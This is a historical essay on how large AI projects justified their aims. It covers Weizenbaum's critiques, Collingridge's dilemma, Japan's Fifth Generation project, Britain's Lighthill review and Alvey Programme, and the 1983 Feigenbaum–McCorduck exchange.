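# Why build it? Purpose and safety questions in large AI projects, from the Fifth Generation computer to the AGI labs

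## The charge against capability-first projects, and how to test it

Since the early 1980s, governments and companies have repeatedly spent very large sums trying to give machines a new mental capability. Japan paid for a "Fifth Generation" of computers that would reason with knowledge, and the European Union paid for an attempt to simulate the human brain. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies are now pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most people use the term to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, although its definition is disputed. Some companies also aim to build superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

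Critics of such projects complain that the backers argue at length about how to build the machine and how soon it will arrive, but say very little about why anyone should build it. Some researchers now make this complaint about AGI as a research goal, but it is older than any of these projects. Nearly every sponsor offers some reason, which makes the complaint easier to make than to check. Checking it requires defining a few terms first.

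An *AI megaproject* is a state or corporate programme that commits very large sums over years to one ambitious machine capability. Its sponsors set a *capability goal* when they describe what a machine will be able to do, such as match human reasoning, and a *use goal* when they name a problem they mean to solve for someone, such as care for an ageing population. A *purpose question* is about whether a capability should exist, for whom, and in preference to what. A *safety question* starts from the assumption that someone will build the capability, and is about what harm it could do and how to prevent it. A company can employ hundreds of people to work on safety questions without ever discussing a purpose question.

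### One ministry, two proposals

Suppose a health ministry receives two proposals at the same price, one to build a machine that reasons like a doctor and the other to reduce missed diagnoses in rural clinics.

Officials who read the first proposal will want to know which parts of a doctor's reasoning the machine must reproduce, what test would show that it had done so, how much computing power it needs, and whether another country is ahead. A cautious official will add safety questions, such as how often the machine will be wrong and who is liable when it is. These questions are sensible, but they all presuppose that the machine will be built. Nobody has an obvious occasion to ask which patients lack a doctor, whether what they lack is reasoning or an X-ray machine, or whether the money would do more good if spent on nurses' salaries.

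Under the second proposal, officials start by asking how many diagnoses the clinics miss, and of which diseases. They then ask whether this happens because clinicians reason badly, because blood samples take nine days to reach a laboratory, or because patients cannot afford the bus, and whether software would help more than a telephone line to a specialist. The public can also judge whether the programme has failed by checking after five years whether the number of missed diagnoses has fallen.

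This wording has drawbacks too. Nobody will ask what a machine with a doctor's reasoning might do for drug research or outside medicine, and a ministry that funds only programmes of this kind will probably never pay for basic research whose uses nobody can yet name. If software does best in the comparison, officials may see it as an improvement to clinics and skip the safety questions they would have asked about a "machine doctor".

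A use goal also doesn't prove that anyone asked why the project should be built. Sponsors can choose the machine first and look for a problem afterwards. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes roughly this pattern in European Union innovation policy, where officials typically start from a technology already under way and point to problems it might address, and far less analysis starts from the problem. A list of benefits in a project's brochure is therefore weak evidence that its sponsors started from a problem.

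### Four checks

A fairer test looks past the wording to what the sponsors did. Four checks cover most of it:

1. Did the sponsors give a specific reason? "It will benefit humanity" would justify almost any project. "It will cut missed diagnoses in rural clinics" would not.
2. Could that reason prove false? Some result must exist that would oblige the sponsors to admit failure even if the machine worked.
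3. Did anyone compare alternatives? Two chip designs for the same machine do not count. The comparison has to include ways of reaching the same end without the machine.
4. Did anyone have power to refuse?

The fourth check needs two more definitions. A *review mechanism* is any arrangement by which someone other than the builders examines a project's aims, risks or results. Reviewers have *power to refuse* if they can stop, delay or change the project, though many can only advise. The grounds for refusal also matter, because a board with authority only over safety can't block a machine for being pointless.

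A project can pass all four checks with a capability goal or fail them all with a use goal. The checks also don't test whether the reason for a project is a good one, so a well-run weapons programme might pass easily.

### Weizenbaum's "ought" and the replies to it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the charge into something like its present form before any of the megaprojects began. His *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) parodied the standard essay on the subject, whose writer praises computers, admits some dangers, promises that cleverer technology will remove them and ends by pleading for more research money. Weizenbaum wrote that a simple man faced with an enormous data bank might ask "Do we need these things?", while the technical mind asks what "electronic wizardry" will make them safe. He thought that safety questions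 like the second had crowded out purpose questions like the first, and he warned that "whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers." He also called it thoroughly immoral to build something because someone else otherwise will. This justification is now familiar as the *race argument*, which holds that we must build a capability because a rival will otherwise build it first.

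Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) grew out of his alarm at how people had received ELIZA, his program that played a psychotherapist in a first interview. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that he picked a non-directive style of therapy because the patient then supplies all the knowledge and the program needs none. Admirers nonetheless hailed ELIZA as the beginning of electronic psychotherapy for the many patients who could not get a therapist. Weizenbaum was appalled by this use goal, even though it was humane.

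Weizenbaum saw no way to set an upper limit on how intelligent a computer might become, so the book's argument does not depend on machines being stupid. He held that a computer would learn through a different experience of the world from a human being's, and that its intelligence would therefore stay alien to some human affairs. The limits on what people should use computers for are thus ethical, and cannot be settled by what computers can do. In the sentence that Angus singles out, Weizenbaum concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", since nobody knows how to make them wise.

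The word "now" leaves that conclusion open to revision if someone builds a wise machine, but a better machine would not overcome his objection to machine psychotherapy. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) compared machine psychotherapy with lobotomy, which also "cures" certain disorders while harming the patient. He feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects, a harm that no success rate would rule out.

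John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, had written a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In Weizenbaum's retelling, McCarthy attributed its argument to "new left" politics. He agreed that computers should not do what nobody should do, but saw no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. On that view, if a task is justified, a machine that does it well needs no further justification. Weizenbaum had remarked that people who know who they are need not ask what they should do. McCarthy found something menacing in this, because applying it to a particular case would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum replied that he meant the reverse, that nobody needs experts on moral questions.

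McCarthy's worry needs a better answer than that. Weizenbaum left the decision to the conscience of the individual computer scientist, who "can and must decide". But if a scientist refuses to work on a project with a large budget, the project will hire someone else. Such a project can be stopped only if particular people have the authority to say no, and then it is fair to ask who chose them.

The geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg (1976) raised a different doubt in a review for *The New York Times*, where he did not share Weizenbaum's "confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous". Weizenbaum expected governments and other large organisations to use speech recognition for eavesdropping. Lederberg granted that it might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but added that it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. Lederberg had the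 stronger argument. One of Weizenbaum's criteria for rejecting research was that it would have "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", which would rule out almost every successful invention. Downes, a writer on educational technology, quotes this criterion and finds it weakly grounded. Lederberg's objection is a reason to doubt predictions of harm, but not a reason to stop asking whom a machine is for. His own reply began to answer that question by considering both wiretappers and typists.

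The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that how well a computer makes decisions is an empirical question, to be answered from its record and the justifications it can offer. His example was MYCIN, a program of some 200 rules that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. MYCIN was closer to the example of the rural clinics than to the machine that reasons like a doctor, because physicians often have to prescribe before a laboratory has identified the bacterium, and not all of them are specialists. Moor also distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it, which somebody has to grant. A good record can show that a computer has the ability, but it doesn't settle Weizenbaum's question of whether a hospital ought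 to hand over the decision.

The book's real gap, as Angus found, is that Weizenbaum attacked calculation at length without saying what kind of judgement should replace it or why societies keep choosing calculation. He insisted on a question but supplied little method for answering it. He was still pressing it in 1983, when his review of a book on Japan's Fifth Generation project led to a bad-tempered exchange of letters with Feigenbaum and McCorduck in *The New York Review of Books*.

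### Collingridge's dilemma and the timing of review

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out a general form of Lederberg's doubt about foresight in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. In his words, quoted by Genus and Stirling, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

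*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why people know so little about a technology's effects early on. A young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only after people have built it into products, spread it widely and arranged social and economic life around it.

Collingridge gave several reasons why changing a technology late is expensive. One is what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast high growth in demand as a precaution and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast seems justified. Another reason is competition. Once rival firms or states all imagine the same future, they race to reach it and stop considering alternatives. Scale makes both problems worse. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence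 on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. An AI megaproject has most of them almost by definition. Weizenbaum had noticed something similar in software in 1972. By the time a giant system comes into use, most of its programmers have left, nobody fully understands it, and too many people depend on it for anyone to risk a substantial change.

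The dilemma is a bigger problem for safety questions than for purpose questions. Evidence of harm accumulates with use, so a safety review at the outset has little to examine. Much of a purpose review doesn't need that evidence. Before the first contract, officials can already say whom the machine is for, what else the money could buy and what result would count as failure. Late reviewers have more evidence, but they need more power to change anything, because the budget has been spent and staff have careers at stake. Some purpose questions must also wait, because only use will show whether the promised benefit arrives. Funders can partly avoid the dilemma with a *stage gate*, a point at which a project may continue only if it meets conditions that they set in advance, when changing course was still easy.

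Collingridge himself advised keeping several options open, preferring small units with low fixed costs, and learning by trial and error among groups "sharing power, each having a veto". Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who counts as an affected party, or how weaker parties would enforce their veto.

### What a comparison of projects can show

Nobody can know in advance how a new machine will turn out, but he did see one partial remedy, which was to study how similar decisions had gone in the past.

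AI megaprojects are hard to learn from as a group because there are few of them and their goals were not assigned at random. A ministry that already worries about elderly patients may well choose a use goal and also commission a tough review, in which case the ministry's habits explain both, and the goal's wording did not cause the review. Public funders usually have to publish plans and account for the money, while a private company can keep much of its reasoning to itself. Sponsors in the 2020s can also study the harms of widely used AI systems, which sponsors in the 1980s could not. Any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of how a goal was phrased. The published record can also mislead, because a company that published no discussion of purpose may have had a serious one in private, and a ministry may have published its discussion for show.

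This comparison can still support some conclusions. One project whose sponsors set a capability goal and argued seriously about why to build it would refute the charge in its sweeping form. If a reviewer redirected even one project, that would prove the power to refuse can work. The most useful evidence is a project whose next plan had a different goal or budget after reviewers objected, because the funder and the decade stayed the same. Even then, an election or a spending cut in the same year could be the real cause. A comparison of this size cannot establish that wording the goal differently would have produced a better project.

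## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1979–1992

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a ten-year attempt by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to build computers that would reason with stored knowledge and converse in everyday language. Engineers distinguished the four earlier generations of computer by their components, from vacuum tubes to large-scale chips, but the fifth would be distinguished by what it could do. Planning began in 1979, when the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit founded by government and industry, set up a committee under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo.

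The committee's findings, in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), begin with the problems that Japanese society would face in the 1990s rather than with the machine itself.

### Four social needs

The planners wanted computers to raise productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services. They wrote that these sectors had hardly changed while computer control had transformed factories, and that the gap was causing serious social imbalances.

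The planners also wanted Japan to compete and cooperate internationally. The country produced about 15% of its energy and 0.3% of its oil, and could not feed itself. They saw its educated and diligent workforce as its one great asset, and thought these workers should treat information as a new resource comparable to food and energy. Japan had mostly followed other countries in computing, and the planners thought it should stop doing so.

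Their third need was to save energy and resources by controlling consumption better, simulating new energy sources and reducing travel. The fourth was to cope with an ageing society. The planners expected people aged 65 or over to make up 12% of the population by 1990, so medical and welfare costs would rise while the labour force shrank relative to the number of old people. They proposed better medical information systems, aids for disabled people, computer-based education for the old, and systems that would let people work at home.

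Few of the people who wrote this had first-hand knowledge of these problems. The main committee had 22 members, nearly all engineers, computer scientists or managers from electronics firms and laboratories. The exceptions included managers from Fuji Bank and a shipbuilder. Nobody came from a hospital, a farm, a trade union or a welfare ministry. The planners credited a subcommittee on social conditions with outlining many of the tasks, but the published membership lists for 1980 cover only technical subcommittees.

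### The harms that the planners foresaw

The planners also considered some safety questions. They expected malfunctions to do more damage as computers spread, and wanted machines that could find and repair their own faults. They also wanted to prevent the danger of a "runaway computer", partly with malfunction-prevention devices and partly by making the machines more intelligent. Weizenbaum had parodied this way of thinking nine years earlier. The planners also required protection for secrets and built-in barriers to computer crime and unauthorised use.

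Their most serious warning was that Japan must develop the industry with "meticulous care", so that rulers could not make the computer a tool for governing people and computers did not turn against mankind. They concluded that fifth generation computers should be "both usable and likable". This remedy doesn't address the danger of government misuse, because a government that wanted to watch its citizens would find a likable computer more useful than an awkward one. One of the plan's 26 research themes, on networks, includes a data security mechanism, but none would limit what a government could do with the machines.

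A separate chapter on impacts opens with the need to try to foresee every possible effect on society, but almost all the effects it lists are benefits. Farming and fishing might become efficient enough to make Japan self-sufficient in food. Robots would take over work in mines, radioactive places and nursing. Decision-support systems would bring more stable judgement to politics and administration. Another predicted benefit is the end of "distortions in values", a phrase that became better known abroad as a remark by Moto-oka. In context, it refers to differences in productivity between industries, which make goods from backward sectors increasingly expensive.

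The chapter does discuss one harm at some length. The planners wrote that people had too much information and had to work hard to find what they wanted and judge it without bias. But this worried the planners because people would come to doubt the merits of using information, which would be "quite disadvantageous to the progress of information technology". They proposed to solve the problem with a computer that anyone could talk to.

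The planners did not discuss unemployment or war, return to the subject of surveillance, or ask who would be responsible for a bad decision that a machine had recommended. Omitting unemployment was less careless than it now looks, because they expected a shortage of workers. But the plan specifically targeted the work of clerks and fishermen, and some of them could lose their jobs to machines even during a national labour shortage.

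### From social needs to a reasoning machine

The planners described their method as matching "needs" with "seeds", meaning social demands with technologies ready for development. They argued that existing computers were good at arithmetic but poor at handling speech, pictures and sentences, so only trained people could use them. For computers to help in every part of society, lay people had to be able to talk to them. To understand speech, a machine would need a large store of knowledge about the subjects people discuss, and to answer new questions it would have to draw inferences from that store. Artificial intelligence researchers had managed this only with small vocabularies and narrow subjects. The planners blamed these limits mainly on slow computers built for arithmetic, and proposed to build fast ones designed for inference.

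Most of these steps come with a reason, and a sceptic could argue with each. The planners themselves named two other obstacles to artificial intelligence, neither of which a faster machine would remove: researchers lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, and entering data took a lot of labour.

The weakest step in the planners' reasoning came earlier, when they assumed that conversational, reasoning computers would do much for farm output, fuel use or the cost of caring for old people. They did not estimate how much of each problem came from a lack of such computers. In the rural clinics example from the previous section, this would be like noticing missed diagnoses and designing an AI doctor without first checking how many were missed for lack of one.

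The design itself rested on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and leaves the machine to work out what follows. A small medical example needs three lines:

```
takes(sato, warfarin).    interacts(warfarin, aspirin).
avoid(P, D) :- takes(P, M), interacts(M, D).
?- avoid(sato, D).        D = aspirin
```

The first line states two facts, that Sato takes warfarin and that warfarin interacts with aspirin. The second is a rule that a patient P should avoid a drug D if P takes some medicine M that interacts with D. In the third line someone asks what Sato should avoid, and the machine infers that it is aspirin, though nobody has written a procedure for finding the answer.

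The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS, where one inference is a single step of a syllogism. The question about Sato takes three inferences, one to apply the rule and one to match each of its two conditions to a fact. The planners estimated that one inference took an ordinary computer between 100 and 1,000 instructions, and that the machines of 1981 ran at between 10,000 and 100,000 LIPS. That was more than fast enough for the question about Sato, but far too slow for a system with many thousands of rules, where a question can lead to a huge number of possible chains of reasoning.

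The planners' proposed solution was parallel inference. If Sato takes eight medicines, eight processors can check one each at the same time. The planners aimed for a top speed, with many processors working together, of between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS, at least a thousand times faster than existing machines. They also wanted a knowledge store of 100 to 1,000 gigabytes from which the machine could retrieve what it needed within seconds. They showed no calculation deriving these figures from the four social needs, or even from particular applications.

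The plan contains dozens of other numerical targets. The planners did not match them to the social needs, so the table pairs each need with the closest target.

| Social need | Systems proposed | Closest final target |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in lagging sectors | Office automation, decision support, robots | A dictation typewriter handling about 10,000 words |
| International competition and cooperation | Translation, shared databases, design software | Translation with 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation |
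| Saving energy and resources | Simulators, design software, less travel | A simulation computer doing about a billion calculations a second |
| An aged society | Medical systems, education, work at home | Software for pictures as complex as medical photographs |

Only the translation target measured a benefit to a user. The others measured what a machine could do, and a machine could have met them without saving oil or helping old people. Another final target, a program that played the board game Go at amateur grade 1, was unrelated to any of the needs.

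The planners divided the work into three phases. In the initial phase, researchers would specify a core language based on Prolog, an existing logic programming language, simulate six candidate machine designs, and build small computers to help with the research. In the intermediate phase, they would build prototypes and reduce the six designs to three. By the end of the final phase, one or two designs would remain, built as working prototypes with all their software. The plan also included interim targets, such as a translation system with 5,000 words before the one with 100,000.

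The plan called for targets to be set and evaluated every three or four years. This amounted to a set of stage gates, but the conditions concerned techniques. The planners wrote that the overall target should balance demand and economics, but gave no method for measuring demand. They also wanted the project's basic ideas fixed in writing and not changed unless someone clearly detected an error.

### What the money bought

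MITI carried out the plan through a new research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had chaired the planning subcommittee on basic theory. According to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. Michard (1992), a French researcher who attended the closing conference, instead reports about 40 researchers at the start and about 200 by the end, including some visitors from abroad. Most of the staff came from computer companies on three-year assignments.

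ICOT's engineers built a family of parallel inference machines, a programming language called KL1 to run on them, and an operating system written in KL1. They also built a knowledge-base management system and trial applications in chip design, molecular biology, language analysis and theorem proving. The machines passed 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS), the lower end of the range the planners had set. When Japan announced the project, the best Prolog systems reached 40,000 LIPS, according to *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* by David Warren, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol. One inference in KL1 does somewhat less work than one in Prolog, but Warren still counted the result as an improvement of more than three orders of magnitude.

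The design that made KL1 fast also made it harder to use. When a Prolog program reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another possibility, so without further instructions it would find everything that Sato should avoid. KL1 has no such built-in search. Its programmers also had to specify which parts of a task should run in parallel, although a logic program can leave that to the machine. Warren thought this made programming much harder, above all for the complex knowledge-processing applications the project was meant to support. He had a stake in the argument, because his own group was building a system that found the parallelism automatically.

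The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel reached nearly the opposite view in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). He noted that ICOT had produced a remarkable amount of parallel software in about two and a half years, including an operating system of some 133,000 lines, and took this as proof that logic speeds up programming "by orders of magnitude". But no other team had written the same software conventionally. Bibel's claim needed the comparison Warren asked for, between ICOT's applications and the best conventional alternatives built with similar effort.

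By 1992 ordinary commercial processors equalled ICOT's smaller specialised inference machines, and Warren thought that commercial parallel computers might come close to the large ones if someone ported the software. Bibel conceded that general-purpose machines could improve faster than anyone could finish a specialised one, but remained convinced that specialised hardware would prove better in the end.

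### The evaluators of June 1992

Many foreign scientists gave their verdicts on the project at a closed workshop in a Tokyo hotel on 3 June 1992. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), Fuchi, the project's director, chaired it. Ten speakers had ten minutes each, plus five for questions, and the organisers expected to hear from scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project. Japanese evaluators would then use the comments in their final report. Three of the six members of MITI's evaluation group worked for organisations that, by ICOT's account, had taken part in the project. A fourth, Hozumi Tanaka, had sat on a planning subcommittee in 1980.

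The foreign guests also had ties to the project. Bibel and Philip Treleaven, of University College London, had lectured at the October 1981 conference that introduced it to the world, as the contents of Moto-oka's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems* show. Several of the guests were candid about such ties. Bibel acknowledged that people might call him biased. In his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), Keith Clark of Imperial College London declared a "vested interest" as one of the inventors of the type of language that ICOT had adopted. In *Report* (1992), Shapiro, one of the workshop's ten speakers, described the event as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the MITI officials present, in which a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for its extension.

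These people knew the technology well and criticised it freely, especially the hardware. Their closeness to the project matters more for the criteria they chose to judge it. Bibel wrote that an accountant would check the results against the 1981 plan, a journalist would compare them with public expectations, and an economist would measure their commercial effects. He thought the accountant's method "rather meaningless" for basic research, though he believed the project had reached its core milestones. By the economist's standard it was "a total failure" for the moment, because its economic impact was "probably close to zero". As a scientist, he preferred to ask how the world differed from one in which the project had never happened.

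Bibel answered that question by discussing Japan's standing, the training of young researchers and the scientific results, although the question was broad enough to include farmers and old people. The main social effect he named was that other countries had recognised the importance of information technology, and he cited the research programmes they had founded as evidence. He also suggested that the public had mistaken a "vision of knowledge engineering" in the original report for the project's final targets. If he meant the application systems, the public was right, because the planners listed translation, speech and Go under "final target".

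Other evaluators used different criteria and reached similar conclusions. Warren compared ICOT with three research institutes in the United States and Europe and found its achievements on a par with theirs. In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Haridi and Sundström listed three goals: knowledge processing, parallel machines and a language to link them. In his *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992), Treleaven considered the planning the most valuable part, which had brought Japan's experts to a consensus about the future.

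Shapiro returned to the goals he had recorded in 1982. He remembered two: a useful integrated system for the major applications of the coming decade, and greater prestige for Japan. He judged that the project had achieved both. Of the four social needs, his list covers only the international one, as do Warren's remarks on prestige and Bibel's on leadership. None of these evaluators asked whether the project had helped with low productivity outside the factories, energy or care of the elderly.

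Their defence was that basic research needs longer than ten years to affect an economy. That is a reasonable view of research, but the planners had expected fifth generation computers to be in wide use during the 1990s and had offered them as a way to deal with that decade's difficulties.

Shapiro came closest to asking again how the technology would be used. He wrote that ICOT had shown its approach was practical but not that it was superior, partly because its staff had developed the applications in "an artificial setup". He believed that the people who need an application should develop it where they need it. Hervé Gallaire, the former head of a European laboratory with similar aims, more modestly suggested trying to write a payroll package in his *Report on FGCS Project*.

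### Did the reasons decide anything?

The Fifth Generation planners explained on their first pages why they wanted to build it. They gave figures, and their reasons were much more specific than a promise to benefit humanity. The project therefore passes the first of the four checks, and the charge that nobody asks why, at least in its simple form, is false here.

The second check gives different results for the plan's technical and social goals. The technical goals could fail in dozens of measurable ways. The planners set no figures for hospital costs, fuel or farm output, so the social goals could hardly fail. Even if the cost of caring for the old had doubled during the 1990s, the plan would not have required anyone to admit failure. Translation was the exception among the social goals, because anyone could test its accuracy and cost.

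On the third check, the planners compared six computer designs with each other at length, but they did not compare any of them with alternatives that weren't computers, such as more nurses, better-insulated buildings or larger farms.

MITI funded the project and could have refused to. But its Electronics Policy Division had organised the original planning, and the same division sent its director to hear the evaluators in 1992. The planners assigned the evaluation and selection of techniques to the central group that would also run the project. The foreign scientists could only advise, and they did so after MITI had spent nearly all the money. They urged MITI to keep ICOT going and to move its software to ordinary computers. From April 1993 ICOT ran a two-year follow-on project to merge its technology with existing computers. Little of this change can be credited to the workshop, because Bibel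 already knew of a plan to move the software when he wrote his report.

A reason governs a decision if the decision would have gone differently without it. By that standard, the international need governed some of the project's decisions. It explains why the planners chose an original design over another effort to catch up, and why they made translation a central application. It also fits MITI's decision to give the software away, which Shapiro connected with the early promise to share results with the world.

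The other three needs are much harder to find in the project's choices. The best evidence of their influence is that the planners asked for a computer that lay people could use. Yet ICOT adopted a core language that Warren considered too low-level even for most programmers' purposes. He also thought ICOT had perhaps put too much effort into hardware and operating systems, and too little into the knowledge-processing software and applications that were central to the original idea. A ministry that cared only about Japan's place in computing could have adopted almost the same plan for the inference machine.

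## The American and British responses and their critics, 1973–1993

Politicians and industrialists in Britain and the United States saw Japan's Fifth Generation project as a threat to their own computer industries. Both governments responded with large programmes, which supporters justified largely on the grounds that their countries were in a race with Japan. This was a change of policy in Britain, where a sceptical review in 1973 had discouraged the state from funding artificial intelligence for most of a decade.

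### Lighthill's review and its price

The Science Research Council, which funded AI research at British universities, was receiving more and more applications in the field and wanted an outsider's opinion. It asked James Lighthill, professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, who completed his survey in two months. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a history based partly on Lighthill's papers, records that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. The council published the survey, with comments by other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

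Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Researchers in category A wanted machines to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading typescript. Those in category C built computer models of the nervous system to understand it. Category B was a bridge between the two, and its researchers built robots and programs that stacked coloured blocks or played chess. Lighthill found the aims of A and C clear, but he doubted anyone had given good reasons for spending money on B, which aimed at a capability and had no use of its own.

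His treatment of category A came close to the third of the four checks, because he compared AI with other ways of doing the same job. Engineers had used classical control theory to automate the landing of airliners, which takes intricate human skill, and had convinced the regulator that their system would fail less than once in ten million landings. AI programs for recognising patterns could not yet compete with conventional methods of this kind.

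Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at every step must consider 1,000 sequences to look three steps ahead, and 10 billion to look ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let the program look only three steps further. He found that programs succeeded when their designers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the problem. His best example was Dendral, a program for working out chemical structures that Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg had helped to create at Stanford. Lighthill took this dependence on human knowledge as a setback for AI's larger ambitions, but Feigenbaum later used the same finding to argue for a huge investment.

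The review had weaknesses. Lighthill called it a "highly personal view", and he speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children. Agar found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report at the start, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career in tying research closely to practical problems. He was therefore unlikely to admire robots that stacked blocks. Donald Michie, who led much of the work at Edinburgh, complained into the 1980s that Lighthill was unqualified, had hurried, and had consulted too few experts. The last complaint is only partly fair, since Lighthill drew on the writings or comments of some 50 people, including Michie.

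Lighthill could only advise, but the council that had hired him could refuse funding. In 1972, scientists were writing to him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He responded by comparing earlier forecasts with what had happened since, which enthusiasts inside the field had not done.

The refusal also harmed work to which Lighthill's reasons did not apply. The *Lighthill Report*'s online editors describe a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council, although Lighthill had supported much of categories A and C. In 1982 two Cambridge scientists who surveyed British AI recommended significantly upgrading staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Lighthill insisted that his report had helped Edinburgh to flourish. Some of his technical judgments are also out of date. He thought computer recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach", which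 was reasonable in 1972 but is plainly untrue now. Weizenbaum objected to what AI should never do, whereas Lighthill objected to what it had so far failed to do, and an objection of that kind needs a set date for review.

### Alvey: Britain looks again

Britain reconsidered AI because of Japan. In 1982 the government set up a committee under John Alvey, head of research and development at British Telecom. According to the government's explanation in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the information technology industry had asked for the committee because it was worried about "the increasing threat of overseas competition". The resulting five-year Alvey Programme had a budget of £350 million. The government provided £200 million and industry the rest, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). The programme supported AI again, under the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based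 Systems".

Supporters did give a reason beyond keeping up. In a Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1984), a speaker said that the programme should bring "substantial increases in efficiency and productivity" to industries that depend on information. This claim could be tested, because productivity can be measured. But ministers mostly consulted people who stood to benefit from the programme. According to Hansard, Kenneth Baker, the minister responsible, told the Commons in February 1983 that such a large investment would determine the direction of much of the industry's research, and that he had therefore "consulted widely with the industries". Firms that had asked for a committee then advised on whether to fund its proposals, though they had some reason to be careful because they would have to pay part of the cost.

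Researchers from the universities of Manchester and Sussex evaluated Alvey as it ran, from 1983 to 1990, an arrangement the Fifth Generation project lacked. *To every thing there is a season* (University of Manchester, 2018), by one of those researchers, describes the programme as a response to Japan's work on parallel computing. The Scientist's *Alvey provides model for collaboration* commended it for getting universities, government and competing firms to work together. Treleaven likewise thought that the main effect of Japan's project abroad was on how governments organised research, because European companies and universities had previously had little contact. Collaboration may have been worth the money, but bringing researchers together does not necessarily make any industry more productive.

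### The case for an American Fifth Generation

Americans who wanted a similar programme had a manifesto in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that programs perform well when they contain expert knowledge, that new parallel machines could apply this knowledge much faster, and that cheaper chips made such machines affordable. In their view, American scientists had made many of the underlying discoveries, but Japan had combined them in a plan. They warned that unless the United States replied with an effort on the scale of the moon landing, it would face "the wimpish end, of the American century" and become a nation of farmers.

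In their chapter on defence, they noted that Israel had recently shot down 79 Syrian aircraft without losing any. They credited this largely to skilled human management of electronic warfare, which they expected computers to take over. They also argued that more accurate weapons would save money because armies would need fewer of them. They concluded that the Pentagon had to have the newest technology and be able to shape it, and that the United States must not lose it to Japan, which they thought was casual about technical secrets.

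Many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", according to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme that followed, but Congress listened to him. He told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". This claim strengthens the argument for a race, because if the machines are coming anyway, the only choice left is who will own them. It also sets aside the question of why anyone should build them, without answering it.

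### Weizenbaum's review and the authors' reply

Joseph Weizenbaum raised the question of purpose again in The New York Review of Books on 27 October 1983, in his review of Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's The Fifth Generation. He accepted that computers might raise productivity indefinitely, but asked what people would use them to produce. He did not see more video games, fancier televisions and "smarter" weapons as an obvious good. He also asked who would gain and who would lose. Most people must work to feed their families, so a country that hands their work to machines has to support them in some other way. Weizenbaum had no scheme for doing this, but he objected that The Fifth Generation recommended a national project without discussing the problem.

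Weizenbaum next attacked their habit of starting with the machine. The book cited English studies that found many patients were more comfortable with a computer terminal than with a doctor. Weizenbaum wanted to know what was wrong with the doctors, or their working conditions, before anyone replaced them. He thought the same about schools, and called the computer "a solution looking for problems". This was his best argument, and officials could have acted on it, because finding out why patients felt less comfortable with doctors would have cost very little.

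Weizenbaum's claim that the book offered no reasons beyond defence is weaker. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had promised "other compelling reasons", and he found none in the next forty pages. But he had first set aside two reasons that he thought poor, the conveniences they described and the market that America might lose to Japan. He was right that these did not justify spending on the scale of the moon landing. He also warned students that the companies keenest to hire them were mostly building weapons, and urged them to decide what they wanted their talents used for.

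Tohru Moto-oka's remark about "distortions in values" concerned uneven productivity, but Weizenbaum misread it as a promise that computers would painlessly bring everyone's values into line, as totalitarian states do by force. The book's "intelligent newspaper" gave his fear better support. It would learn what made its reader angry and supply the names of groups organised for or against the issue, and Weizenbaum pointed out that the police might want those names too.

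Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied in the issue of 8 December with a mocking open letter. They said that one of the ideas he had attacked, a robot that would listen tirelessly to old people's stories, was "an obvious sendup". Their one substantial argument was a comparison with reading and writing. They wrote that much of the world's wickedness depends on the written word, so readers should decide rationally whether to take part in "such a mixed blessing".

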